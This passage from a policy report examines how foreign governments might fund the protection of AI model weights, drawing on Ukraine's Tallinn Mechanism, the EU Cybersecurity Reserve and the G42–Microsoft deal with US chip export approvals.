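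The Government of Sweden's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025) reported after a meeting in October 2025 that the total in its title included €60.9 million of new money for that year. ThreatCluster's *Tallinn Mechanism Reaffirms Cyber Support for Ukraine Amid Ongoing Russian Aggression* put the total at €302.6 million in March 2026. The difference is exactly €60.9 million, so the later total may count the 2025 money twice.

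Individual projects are small. A project office for the mechanism opened in Kyiv in May 2025, and in its first year it helped complete seven projects worth nearly €6 million in total. By May 2026, more than 20 others were under way and donors were reviewing about 70. D's €40 million would pay for more than 40 projects of the average size of the seven completed ones.

Operators of critical infrastructure, some of them private companies, can receive help. But the recipients EU Cyber Direct names are all public bodies, including the Chornobyl nuclear plant and the border guard service. Regions can benefit too. Italy spent almost €900,000 on two projects in Ternopil, and Babel says the money went towards modernising digital infrastructure and building a secure network. The mechanism is therefore better evidence of how donors and a host government work together than of how a private company responds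 to their help.

In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid. It later shut down USAID, which had paid for cyber security work at Ukrainian infrastructure operators. The mechanism continued with funding from other donors. The United States was still a member in October 2025, but it is not among the eight countries that EU Cyber Direct credits with funding the completed and current projects.

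If a donor abandoned D halfway through an upgrade, D could probably afford to finish the work, but it could not replace classified warnings about foreign hackers. D would therefore be unwise to build its defences around those warnings without some assurance that they would continue.

### How a project reaches a donor

A Ukrainian organisation that wants help submits a project through an online catalogue. One working group checks whether it is technically sound, and a second, with officials from many parts of the government, checks whether it fits national priorities. Foreign donors then choose which approved projects to fund, so a project needs both Ukraine's approval and a donor's funding.

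Donors buy the equipment and services through their own development agencies and contractors, such as Germany's GIZ and the American company DAI, so Ukrainian authorities do not manage the money. This makes it harder for anyone in Ukraine to divert the funds, but it adds several layers of coordination. By early 2025 many projects had approval and willing donors but were moving slowly. Ukraine's digital ministry proposed the project office to deal with these delays. Estonia's development agency, ESTDEV, says it paid for the office at first and that Britain and Italy were to take over the funding in 2026.

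Donors' control over purchasing also gives companies from their own countries a good chance of winning the work. The project office advertises tenders on a website where more than 150 companies from 19 countries registered in the first three months, and it has promoted the scheme to security companies in eight donor countries. Open tenders reduce the risk of favouritism, but security products need updates and support for years, so the recipient may depend on a supplier from a donor country long after the grant runs out. For D, that would mean giving a foreign company lasting access to the systems around its weights.

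### A request to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), Regulation (EU) 2025/38, set up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. In August 2025 the Commission agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run it, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). The Reserve's whole budget is less than the grant D would need for one upgrade.

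Suppose D, again a French company, discovers intruders in its network and wants help from the Reserve. Only public authorities can apply, so D would have to persuade France's cyber crisis authority or national incident response team to apply on its behalf.

France could do so only if D belonged to one of the critical sectors in EU cybersecurity law, such as energy, transport or digital infrastructure. The law does not name AI developers, but D might qualify as a provider of cloud or data centre services, depending on how it sold access to its models. The incident would also have to be significant, which broadly means that it severely disrupts D's services, causes D serious financial loss or considerably harms others. A theft that nobody noticed for a year could eventually meet this test, but an emergency team could do little by then.

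Before requesting help, France must take all appropriate measures of its own. Its request must describe D, the likely damage, the help France wants, what it has already done and, where relevant, what other support D could get. This resembles a test of additionality, but the Act does not exclude a company that could easily hire the same experts itself.

ENISA has to answer each request within 48 hours. It considers how severe the incident is, how important the victim is and whether the damage could spread to other countries. If it receives several equally strong requests at once, it puts member states ahead of EU institutions and non-EU countries.

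A private security company then does the work. ENISA chooses these companies in advance, and they must show that they have suitable staff, protect confidential information and have no conflicts of interest. France may also require security clearances. The EU generally excludes companies under foreign control, unless European ones lack the capacity and the security risk is proportionate. Within two months after the work ends, France must report on the results and lessons to the Commission, ENISA and two networks of national cyber officials. The Act protects confidential information, but a developer might still worry about a report on its defences reaching that many governments.

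### Emergency help for stolen weights

The Reserve is a poor fit for weight security because it mainly responds to attacks that have already happened. Responders can restore a hospital's files from backups, but they cannot take back a thief's copy of a model's weights.

The outside experts could help if the theft were still in progress. But at the limit of one megabyte per second in RAND's example, only about 9% of a two-terabyte file would have left D's servers in the 48 hours that ENISA has to reply, and D could stop the rest by disconnecting the servers without waiting for anyone. The experts would be more useful for finding out how the intruders got in and whether they had copied the weights from somewhere else.

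Preparation matters more for D, and the Act allows some of it. If nobody uses the working days that the Reserve's companies have committed, those days can go towards services such as exercises and training. The Act also supports voluntary tests of companies in the most critical sectors, including simulated attacks. The EU pays for these tests mainly through grants to member states, and a national authority can check whether a company has acted on the recommendations. A similar scheme for AI developers would be closer to what weight security requires.

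### Terms for countries outside the EU

A country outside the EU can use the Reserve if it takes part in the Digital Europe Programme, the EU fund that pays for the Reserve, under an agreement that covers this kind of help. The country must tell the Commission how prepared it is for cyberattacks and update this at least once a year. The Commission checks each year whether the country is keeping to the agreement and whether helping it fits EU foreign and security policy. If so, the Council, where member states' governments meet, can authorise support for up to a year at a time.

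Moldova was the first non-EU country to gain access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The Council authorised support in July 2025, and ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support* dates the first deployment there to September. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed another year of support for Moldova in its *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision authorising support* (2026). The Council approved Ukraine's access on 15 June 2026, four weeks after the Commission proposed it, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

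The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision on authorising support* (2026) for Ukraine argues that cyberattacks often spread across borders, so stronger defences in neighbouring countries also protect the EU. A foreign donor would have the same reason to protect D. But the EU reviews its help every year and can then end it for reasons unrelated to the victim. If D's government quarrelled with the EU, D could lose its protection along with everyone else in the country.

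Very little is public about how the Reserve has been used. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*, reported in May 2026 that ENISA would not reveal the services or their users. In its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), ENISA praises the "significant number of services delivered in 2025", but it moved from an older support programme to the Reserve that year, so the phrase does not show how often the Reserve itself was used. Officials practised activating the Reserve in a 2026 exercise with simulated attacks on ports and railways, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*.

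ENISA has a good reason for this secrecy, since other hackers could use a list of victims to choose targets. But the secrecy also prevents companies from finding out whether a competitor received free help. This conflict would be more severe for a fund for AI developers, because it would have only a few possible recipients and each would want to know what the others got.

### The host government's consent

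A foreign team can secure D's weights only if the host government allows it to work in the country, D gives the team access to its systems, and the donor allows the team to take the donor's tools and secrets abroad. When the United States secured Russian nuclear sites, the Russian state gave the first two permissions itself.

A host country must consent twice to help from the Reserve, first by agreeing to the terms of access and then through a request from its own authorities each time it needs help. Ukraine's parliament ratified the agreement on access, according to Odessa Journal, and Moldova's government approved a draft law for the same purpose, according to Moldpres' *Moldova to be able to access European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve*.

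For weight security, the general agreement is the less troubling of the two. France has a legitimate interest in knowing which foreign agencies operate on its territory, and it may understand better than D how those agencies behave. An assessment of D could also expose weaknesses in cloud services or software that French ministries use. France might reasonably want its own experts to supervise the work.

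The power to decide on each company separately is easier to abuse. Suppose the United States offers to protect both D and D's richer French rival. France could block help for D because D had refused to give a ministry special access to its models, or because officials wanted the rival to win. It could also block help for the rival to keep the Americans away from the country's best model. In each case France could cite national security, and outsiders would have no good way to check whether that was the real reason.

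An agreement could limit this power by setting eligibility criteria for developers in advance. France would then have, say, 30 days to object to a particular project, and would have to give its reasons to a court or committee that could see secret evidence. This would make it harder for France to punish D quietly. It might also make France less willing to sign, because some governments would rather refuse foreign help than let anyone review a national security decision.

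### The firm's consent

Ukrainian operators submit their own projects to the Tallinn Mechanism, so they have asked for help before any foreigners arrive. The Reserve's rules protect companies less, because the security company must have a contract with the public authority that requested help, but the affected company need not be a party to it. The Act does not give responders a right to enter a company's network over its objections, though a company under attack may feel it has little choice.

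D would have good reason to insist on being a party to the contract. All these contracts must deal with liability, but the Commission, ENISA and the public authority bear no contractual liability for damage that the services cause to third parties. If the responders crashed a training run, D would want its own contractual claim against the security company.

D would probably fear espionage more, since a thorough test gives the team most of what a spy would want to know. Hackers might steal even an honest team's notes, and the donor might have AI companies of its own that would benefit from D's secrets.

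Suppose letting in the donor's team adds just one percentage point to the chance of theft, so the upgrade cuts that chance by nine points instead of ten. D's expected saving falls from €60 million to €54 million, and the grant it needs rises from €40 million to €46 million. The donor would then break even only if a theft would do about €511 million of damage to its own population, up from €400 million.

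This calculation assumes that a theft through the donor's team would cost as much as any other. If the donor took the weights, its population might suffer little harm or even benefit. D's loss could exceed the usual €600 million if a foreign competitor received the model. D could therefore have good reason to refuse an offer that looked generous to the donor.

To reassure D, the testers could give it the detailed findings and tell the donor only whether D had reached the agreed security level. D could also choose the testers from a list that the donor and the host had both approved. But the donor would then have to rely on a short certificate, which might be weak evidence if D had picked the testers. Having a second team repeat part of the test would help, but it would expose D's systems to more people.

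### The donor's consent

Even a donor that wants to help may be unwilling to share its best methods. Governments restrict the export of some hacking tools and classify the techniques their intelligence services use. An aid agency may therefore need permission from another part of its government to offer anything beyond ordinary commercial products.

The Reserve largely avoids this problem by hiring private companies, which bring their own tools. The Tallinn Mechanism has gone a little further. The Italian Foreign Ministry said in March 2026 that national cyber agencies, initially led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had recently begun giving technical advice on the Mechanism's projects. Giving advice reveals less than handing over a tool, and Ukraine was defending itself against a country that these agencies also regarded as a threat.

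This makes additionality harder to achieve across borders, because the secret methods that would add the most to D's security are the hardest to export. D could use them to detect the donor's spying, and so could the French government if D shared them. A donor would be especially reluctant to share them if D's country were a rival, even though a theft from D might be just as dangerous.

If the donor's team finds an unknown flaw in software that D and many others use, the donor must also choose between reporting it so that everyone can fix it and keeping it secret so that its spies can use it to enter other networks. D would want a promise that the donor would report every flaw it found, but an intelligence agency might prefer not to take part on those terms.

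### Direct payment, host government or international fund

The donor could pay D directly, give the money to D's government to pass on, or contribute to an international fund. Each route gives a different party control over which developer gets help.

| Route | Who selects the developer | Who is likely to learn its weaknesses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the firm | Donor | The donor's team | The host government objects or retaliates |
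| Through the host government | Host government | Host officials and their contractors | The host favours one developer or saves its own money |
| International fund | The fund's managers, probably at the host's request | The fund's testers, and perhaps its contributors | Contributors disagree or demand too much information |

Direct payment involves the fewest people, so it is the quickest route and the easiest to keep secret. It suits cases where the donor and the host are close allies and D already trusts the donor. The host could still refuse visas to the donor's staff or treat D as a company under foreign influence, so D would take a risk by accepting the money without telling its government.

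Paying through the host respects its authority more but adds a second fungibility problem. If France had already planned to give D €40 million, an American contribution of the same size would save the French treasury €40 million and make D's weights no safer. The Tallinn Mechanism lets the host choose projects without controlling the money, which removes the risk of diversion, but Ukraine could still cut its own security budget in response to the aid.

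A fund could spread the cost. If ten governments each paid €4 million of D's €40 million, each would need only €40 million of the potential damage to fall on its own population to justify its payment, instead of the €400 million that a single donor needs. Smaller countries could help protect a model that none of them would secure alone. The fund would also be less vulnerable to a change in one donor's policy, which affected the Tallinn Mechanism when the United States cut aid.

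It is hard to get countries to agree on whom to protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund can help rival states partly because all of them fear nuclear terrorism. Governments that fear the theft of D's weights may also want D to lose to their own developers, and some may be planning to steal the weights themselves. If such a government joined a fund for weight security, D would not want it to see the findings. The fund might have to take money from some countries without sharing information with them, and not every contributor would accept that.

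For protection up to about SL4, a fund could use commercial testers who gave their detailed findings only to D, with the host agreeing to the programme as a whole. The host would keep some control, and no single donor would see D's defences. SL5 would probably require secrets that governments would not share with an international fund. Direct cooperation between close allies seems more realistic at that level, and a developer in a country without such an ally would have to rely on its own government.

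## G42, Microsoft and the effect of foreign security deals on national champions

A close ally of a developer's government could give the developer protection that its competitors cannot get. If the ally helps only one company in the country, the aid may create or strengthen a national champion, a firm that its government favours to represent the country in an industry. The closest case in AI is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that accepted American security conditions and received American investment and chips.

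Microsoft bought shares in G42 under security conditions that the American and Emirati governments helped to shape, and the United States later let G42 buy advanced chips. Because G42 did not receive a security grant, the case is weak evidence of how much security a grant would add. It is better evidence of how much a company benefits from a foreign government's trust, and of which companies gain that trust.

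### Who owns G42

G42 builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models. It is legally a private company, but its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took a stake in 2020, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake in 2021. Microsoft calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company".

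A foreign team that wanted to secure Developer D would need permission from both D and its government. At G42 these are almost the same permission, because the official who advises the state on security also chairs the company. This makes a deal easier to reach, but it also means that nobody independent of the company is likely to object on the government's behalf.

### The 2024 agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. According to Microsoft (2024), its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential technology to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft therefore gained a large customer as well as an investment.

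The security conditions are set out in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, written in close consultation with the US and UAE governments and with members of both parties in Congress. It commits G42 and Microsoft to meet or exceed American standards on cyber and physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks. But The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud division Core42, said the UAE had signed an assurance agreement. Whether the UAE signed matters because a government usually cannot sue under a contract it has not signed. No full text is publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell who may enforce the agreement.

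G42 also agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems, and the investment required negotiation with the Biden administration, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). The White House liked the deal because G42 agreed to remove the hardware (Lim, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024). The US government gave American phone carriers billions of dollars for similar work, but G42 is not known to have received any public money for it, and the prospect of American partners and chips was apparently enough to persuade the company.

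### The chips that followed

The Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced chips, approved them for Microsoft's own data centres in the UAE before it approved them for G42.

| Date of approval | Recipient | What it could import into the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | Chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Chips equal to 60,400 more A100s |
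| November 2025 | G42 | Chips equal to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300s |
| July 2026 | G42, Core42, eight American companies and UAE government agencies | Advanced chips without individual licences |

The November approval came with security and reporting requirements. In February 2026, G42 announced plans to add cryptographic tracking of its chips and checks on who used them. Combs (2026) reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that a senior State Department official called this a potential model for other large companies. The official said the system could assure American policymakers that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. The first Nvidia shipments under the new arrangements had arrived by May 2026, two years after Microsoft's investment.

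Much larger plans depend on these chips. In 2025 the two countries announced a five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, which could eventually use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The campus was to include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. Then war with Iran broke out, and attacks in March 2026 damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE. By September the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

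These agreements were designed mainly to keep American chips away from China, not to protect weights. The two aims overlap, since both require guarded buildings and strict control over who can use the machines. There is little reason to steal G42's own Arabic model, Jais, because G42 and its partners have published its weights. The weights most worth stealing in the UAE are probably those of American models. Microsoft uses its chips there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which presumably puts copies of some of those weights in the country.

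### The national-champion argument

The worry about foreign security deals rests on four premises:

1. A company that a foreign government trusts on security gets better access to chips, partners and contracts.
2. Foreign governments extend this trust to only a few companies.
3. Competitors without it fall behind.
4. The host government then defends the favoured company, which makes its lead harder to challenge.

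If all of them are true, a donor that only wants to prevent theft ends up choosing the winner in another country's AI industry.

### What American trust was worth

G42's access to chips clearly improved, but security was only one reason. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, credited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support in the war against Iran. It also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. Democrats in Congress have questioned whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, also influenced the chip approvals, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A company with equally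 good security in a poorer country without American bases might have received much less.

The evidence on partners and contracts is weaker. G42 had announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2023, six months before the Microsoft deal. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the state oil company ADNOC agreed in November 2026 to use OpenAI's models in a partnership with OpenAI and G42. But ADNOC and G42 had run a joint venture since 2020, so G42 was an obvious choice with or without American approval.

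Where trust does bring better access, that access can replace a grant. Suppose a foreign government promises Developer D easier access to chips if D installs the €100 million upgrade, and the access would earn D an extra €60 million in profit. The upgrade also reduces D's expected losses from theft by €60 million, so D gains €20 million overall and installs it without any public money. However, some of the extra profit may come from customers who would otherwise have bought from D's competitors. The competitors' losses would not appear in any government's budget, so this kind of help is harder to notice than a grant.

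The two kinds of help also add up. If the donor paid for the whole upgrade and gave D easier access to chips, D would be €120 million better off. A donor should therefore estimate the value of any special status before deciding how much cash to add.

### A very short list

The full rule is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The only Emirati companies that BIS approved by name, G42 and Core42, belong to the same group. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs. The eight American companies include Microsoft, OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

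Other companies may apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The list could grow, so its length in July does not prove that BIS wanted to exclude anyone. Still, G42 could buy chips without a licence from the first day, while a local competitor first needed the commerce secretary's approval.

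In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the same quantity of chips on the same day for G42 and its foreign rival Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By late 2026 the two were no longer treated equally, because Humain still relied on a licence that the United States could revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that defence ties and export-control compliance help to explain the difference.

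### Whether competitors fell behind

There is little evidence that G42's status harmed other Emirati developers. Before the deal, G42 was already richer and better connected than they were, so a wider lead afterwards would not by itself show that the deal was responsible. A fair test would compare two similar companies, only one of which had American approval, but the UAE has no other company similar to G42.

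Smaller developers can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. Microsoft says its chips in the UAE support applications from many local and international companies. If G42's approval increases the total supply, a small developer might pay less for computing power than before. But the developer would depend on a supplier that may sell competing models and could learn much about the developer's plans from how much computing power it booked.

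Humain is the best-documented competitor without G42's status, and it has not obviously fallen behind. It can still buy chips, and its own government funds it. It is more plausible that small companies would fall behind without that status, since they have neither access to chips nor government funding.

### The champion came first

The UAE had already chosen G42 as its national champion when the United States made a deal with the company. The UAE's national security adviser was chairing G42 long before Microsoft invested. American trust may have strengthened G42's position at home, but it did not create that position. The UAE does promote G42 abroad. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a page for an American audience, presents the assurance agreement as part of the two countries' relationship, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington has praised the upgrade in export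 status.

The UAE could lose its national champion because of the deal. G42's and Core42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. BIS has not explained what becoming a US company involves. It could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares, and Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

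American ownership would damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets foreign governments run AI on its computers while keeping legal control over their data, but American police with a warrant can demand data that an American company stores in any country. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring G42.

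The national-champion argument therefore needs some revision, because G42's foreign security deal helped a company that its own state already favoured but also made it more dependent on the foreign government. A host state that accepts such a deal for its champion gains capacity but loses some control.

### Mistral as a possible recipient

Mistral, a French developer, would be a more natural candidate for a weight-security grant, because it trains its own general-purpose models and keeps some of the weights private. Like G42, it would already be its government's favourite before any foreign donor offered a grant. Its investors include the French state investment bank Bpifrance and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. President Macron has publicly urged people to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

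Unlike G42, Mistral does not need American approval to buy chips. Under the rule in the Federal Register, BIS enforces its licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in some of them, and France is not in these groups. Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral two months before the G42 deal, and no comparable assurance agreement is publicly known. Washington's conditions for G42 seem to have come from its worries about chips and China, not from a general policy on Microsoft's foreign investments.

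A foreign grant would therefore help Mistral mainly through contracts. If several European defence ministries bought only from developers at SL4, a donor-funded upgrade to that level would let Mistral bid for contracts closed to a French competitor at SL3. The grant might even lead the ministries to set that requirement, since buyers are more likely to insist on SL4 once a local supplier has reached it.

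The donor's nationality would matter too. Mistral attracts European customers partly because it is not American, so American testers in its network could put off some of the customers that better security was supposed to win. German or Dutch money would fit Mistral's image better, although the EU's State aid rules would then apply. France would probably welcome help for Mistral from either source, but it could use its veto to stop a donor from helping a developer it favours less.

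In May 2025 MGX, a state-backed investment firm from Abu Dhabi, announced plans with Mistral, Bpifrance and Nvidia for a large AI campus near Paris. The investment is in computing capacity, but any such site also needs guards, fences and access controls. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM say advanced security can make up as much as 5% of a data centre's construction cost. At that rate, an investor that pays for half of a €10 billion site could put up to €250 million into security without anyone calling it a security subsidy.

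### Small developers and open weights

A developer that publishes its model weights loses nothing by going without a grant that pays only to keep weights secret. But if the grant also brings chips, introductions to ministries or a certificate that customers trust, the developer would miss out on benefits that have nothing to do with secrecy.

Procurement rules could make this worse. If a bank asks every supplier to prove that its weights are safe from theft, a developer of open models fails automatically. If the bank runs such a model on its own servers, the main risk is that somebody alters the weights, so it should ask for protection against tampering instead. Mistral has published the weights of some models and withheld those of others, so it could be eligible for state help with one model but not another.

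This may matter to Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, which has published the weights of many of its Falcon models. BIS did not name the institute in July. BIS exempted UAE government agencies from chip licences, but not state-owned corporations or organisations that only receive government grants, and it is not obvious which group the institute belongs to. If the institute needs separate approval, its record on guarding weights would be little evidence of whether it can be trusted with chips.

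Small developers that keep their weights private may hold models too weak for a foreign government to worry about, and so receive no security help. They could still lose customers to a national champion whose foreign-funded security looks better. It would be fairer for a donor to give them free access to basic tools than to fund upgrades they do not need.

### Replies to the argument

Supporters of foreign security aid can reply that unsecured weights endanger everyone, so some favouritism is acceptable. Weaker competition would have to cost society more than €260 million to cancel out the expected net benefit of Developer D's upgrade. The loss could be that large if D dominated a large market for years, but a single grant is unlikely to have that effect. The reply is strong where the aid really adds security, but it does not justify paying D more than it needs or refusing the same terms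 to a competitor with equally dangerous weights.

Another reply is that a few companies are easier to protect than many. Skilled testers are scarce, and each additional developer gives thieves another place to steal a dangerous model. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each has a 10% chance of a theft in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With two developers, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

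This advantage depends on the risk to each developer staying the same. Attackers who previously spread their efforts over five companies could concentrate on two. If the risk at each rose to about 23%, the chance of at least one theft would be back at 41%. Each theft might also do more damage if the two remaining companies had stronger models. And customers would have only two suppliers, which is a large loss of choice for an uncertain gain in security.

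Concentrating computing on one huge campus also makes it an easy target for missiles, and the UAE is splitting its planned campus into smaller sites. But a developer that runs the same model at ten sites must guard ten copies of the weights. A donor paying for protection against theft would therefore prefer fewer sites than one worried about missiles. The developer could reduce this conflict by keeping its most dangerous model at one or two hardened sites and running weaker models at the others.

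A more promising reply is to base eligibility on what a model can do. A donor could offer help to every developer whose model passed a test of cyber or biological capability, whatever the company's size or nationality. This would stop officials from openly choosing a favourite and direct money to the weights that are most dangerous to lose. G42's exemption is not based on model capability, and BIS judges other commercial applicants case by case on American security and foreign policy interests, including their record of compliance.

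Capability tests also have limits. Training a strong model is so expensive that in many countries only the champion could qualify, so a neutral rule would still select it. The rule could also reward a company for building a more dangerous model. A donor could lessen this effect by limiting the grant to the extra cost of security, which would leave D no better off for crossing the capability threshold.

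### Safeguards and who could enforce them

An open call for applications would at least let other developers ask for the same help. The UAE rule is partly open in this way, because any company operating there can apply for approval and must hear the decision within five days after it is made. But BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, and the rule does not require BIS to publish its reasons for rejecting a company. A rejected developer might never learn whether the problem was its security, its owners or its government's relations with Washington.

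Published criteria would help applicants prepare and make favouritism easier to spot. A donor could publish the required security level, the capability threshold and the share of costs it would cover, while keeping each company's test results secret. It should also state whether foreign policy can override the other criteria. A government is unlikely to give up that power, but disclosing it would let competitors know that good security might not be enough to get funding.

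Sharing tools would do more to reduce the chosen company's advantage. For example, a donor that paid G42 to develop its chip-tracking system could require G42 to license the software to other data centres at cost. For D, the equivalent might be a tool that limits how fast data can leave a server, but D's methods of detecting intruders would have to stay secret.

A donor could recover an unexpected gain by requiring repayment. Suppose a donor gives D €40 million, and the upgrade then wins D a bank contract worth €30 million in profit. D would have needed only €10 million from the donor, so the other €30 million is a windfall. If the donor took all of it back, D would have no reason to seek the contract. If the donor took back half, it would recover €15 million and D would still have an incentive to compete. The donor and D would still argue about whether D had won the contract because of its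 security.

An expiry date can also act as a safeguard. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS a chance to check whether G42 has kept its promises. But it lets the United States ask for unrelated concessions, such as more investment or a stake in the company. A fair review would consider only conditions the donor published at the start.

All these safeguards are harder to enforce abroad. A donor's courts may have no power over D, and D's own courts may be reluctant to help a foreign government collect money from a national champion. The grant contract could send disputes to arbitration in a third country, since most countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. That would help the donor recover money, but it would probably not get inspectors into a building that D or its government had closed.

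A donor has more power over a company that keeps needing something the donor controls. The United States can stop future shipments of chips to G42, and its export rules also cover transfers of the chips inside the UAE. A donor that has already paid for D's upgrade has no similar leverage over D. Even so, the United States may find it hard to stop the shipments, because G42's investors Microsoft and Silver Lake want them to continue, and Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

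Competitors have the strongest reason to complain about favouritism but the fewest ways to do so. In the EU they can take their evidence to the Commission, which can order a company to repay a distorting foreign subsidy. Elsewhere there may be no authority that can act. The donor and the host could agree to let competitors complain to an independent panel that can suspend further payments. Otherwise enforcement would be left to the donor, the host and the favoured company, all of which wanted the deal.
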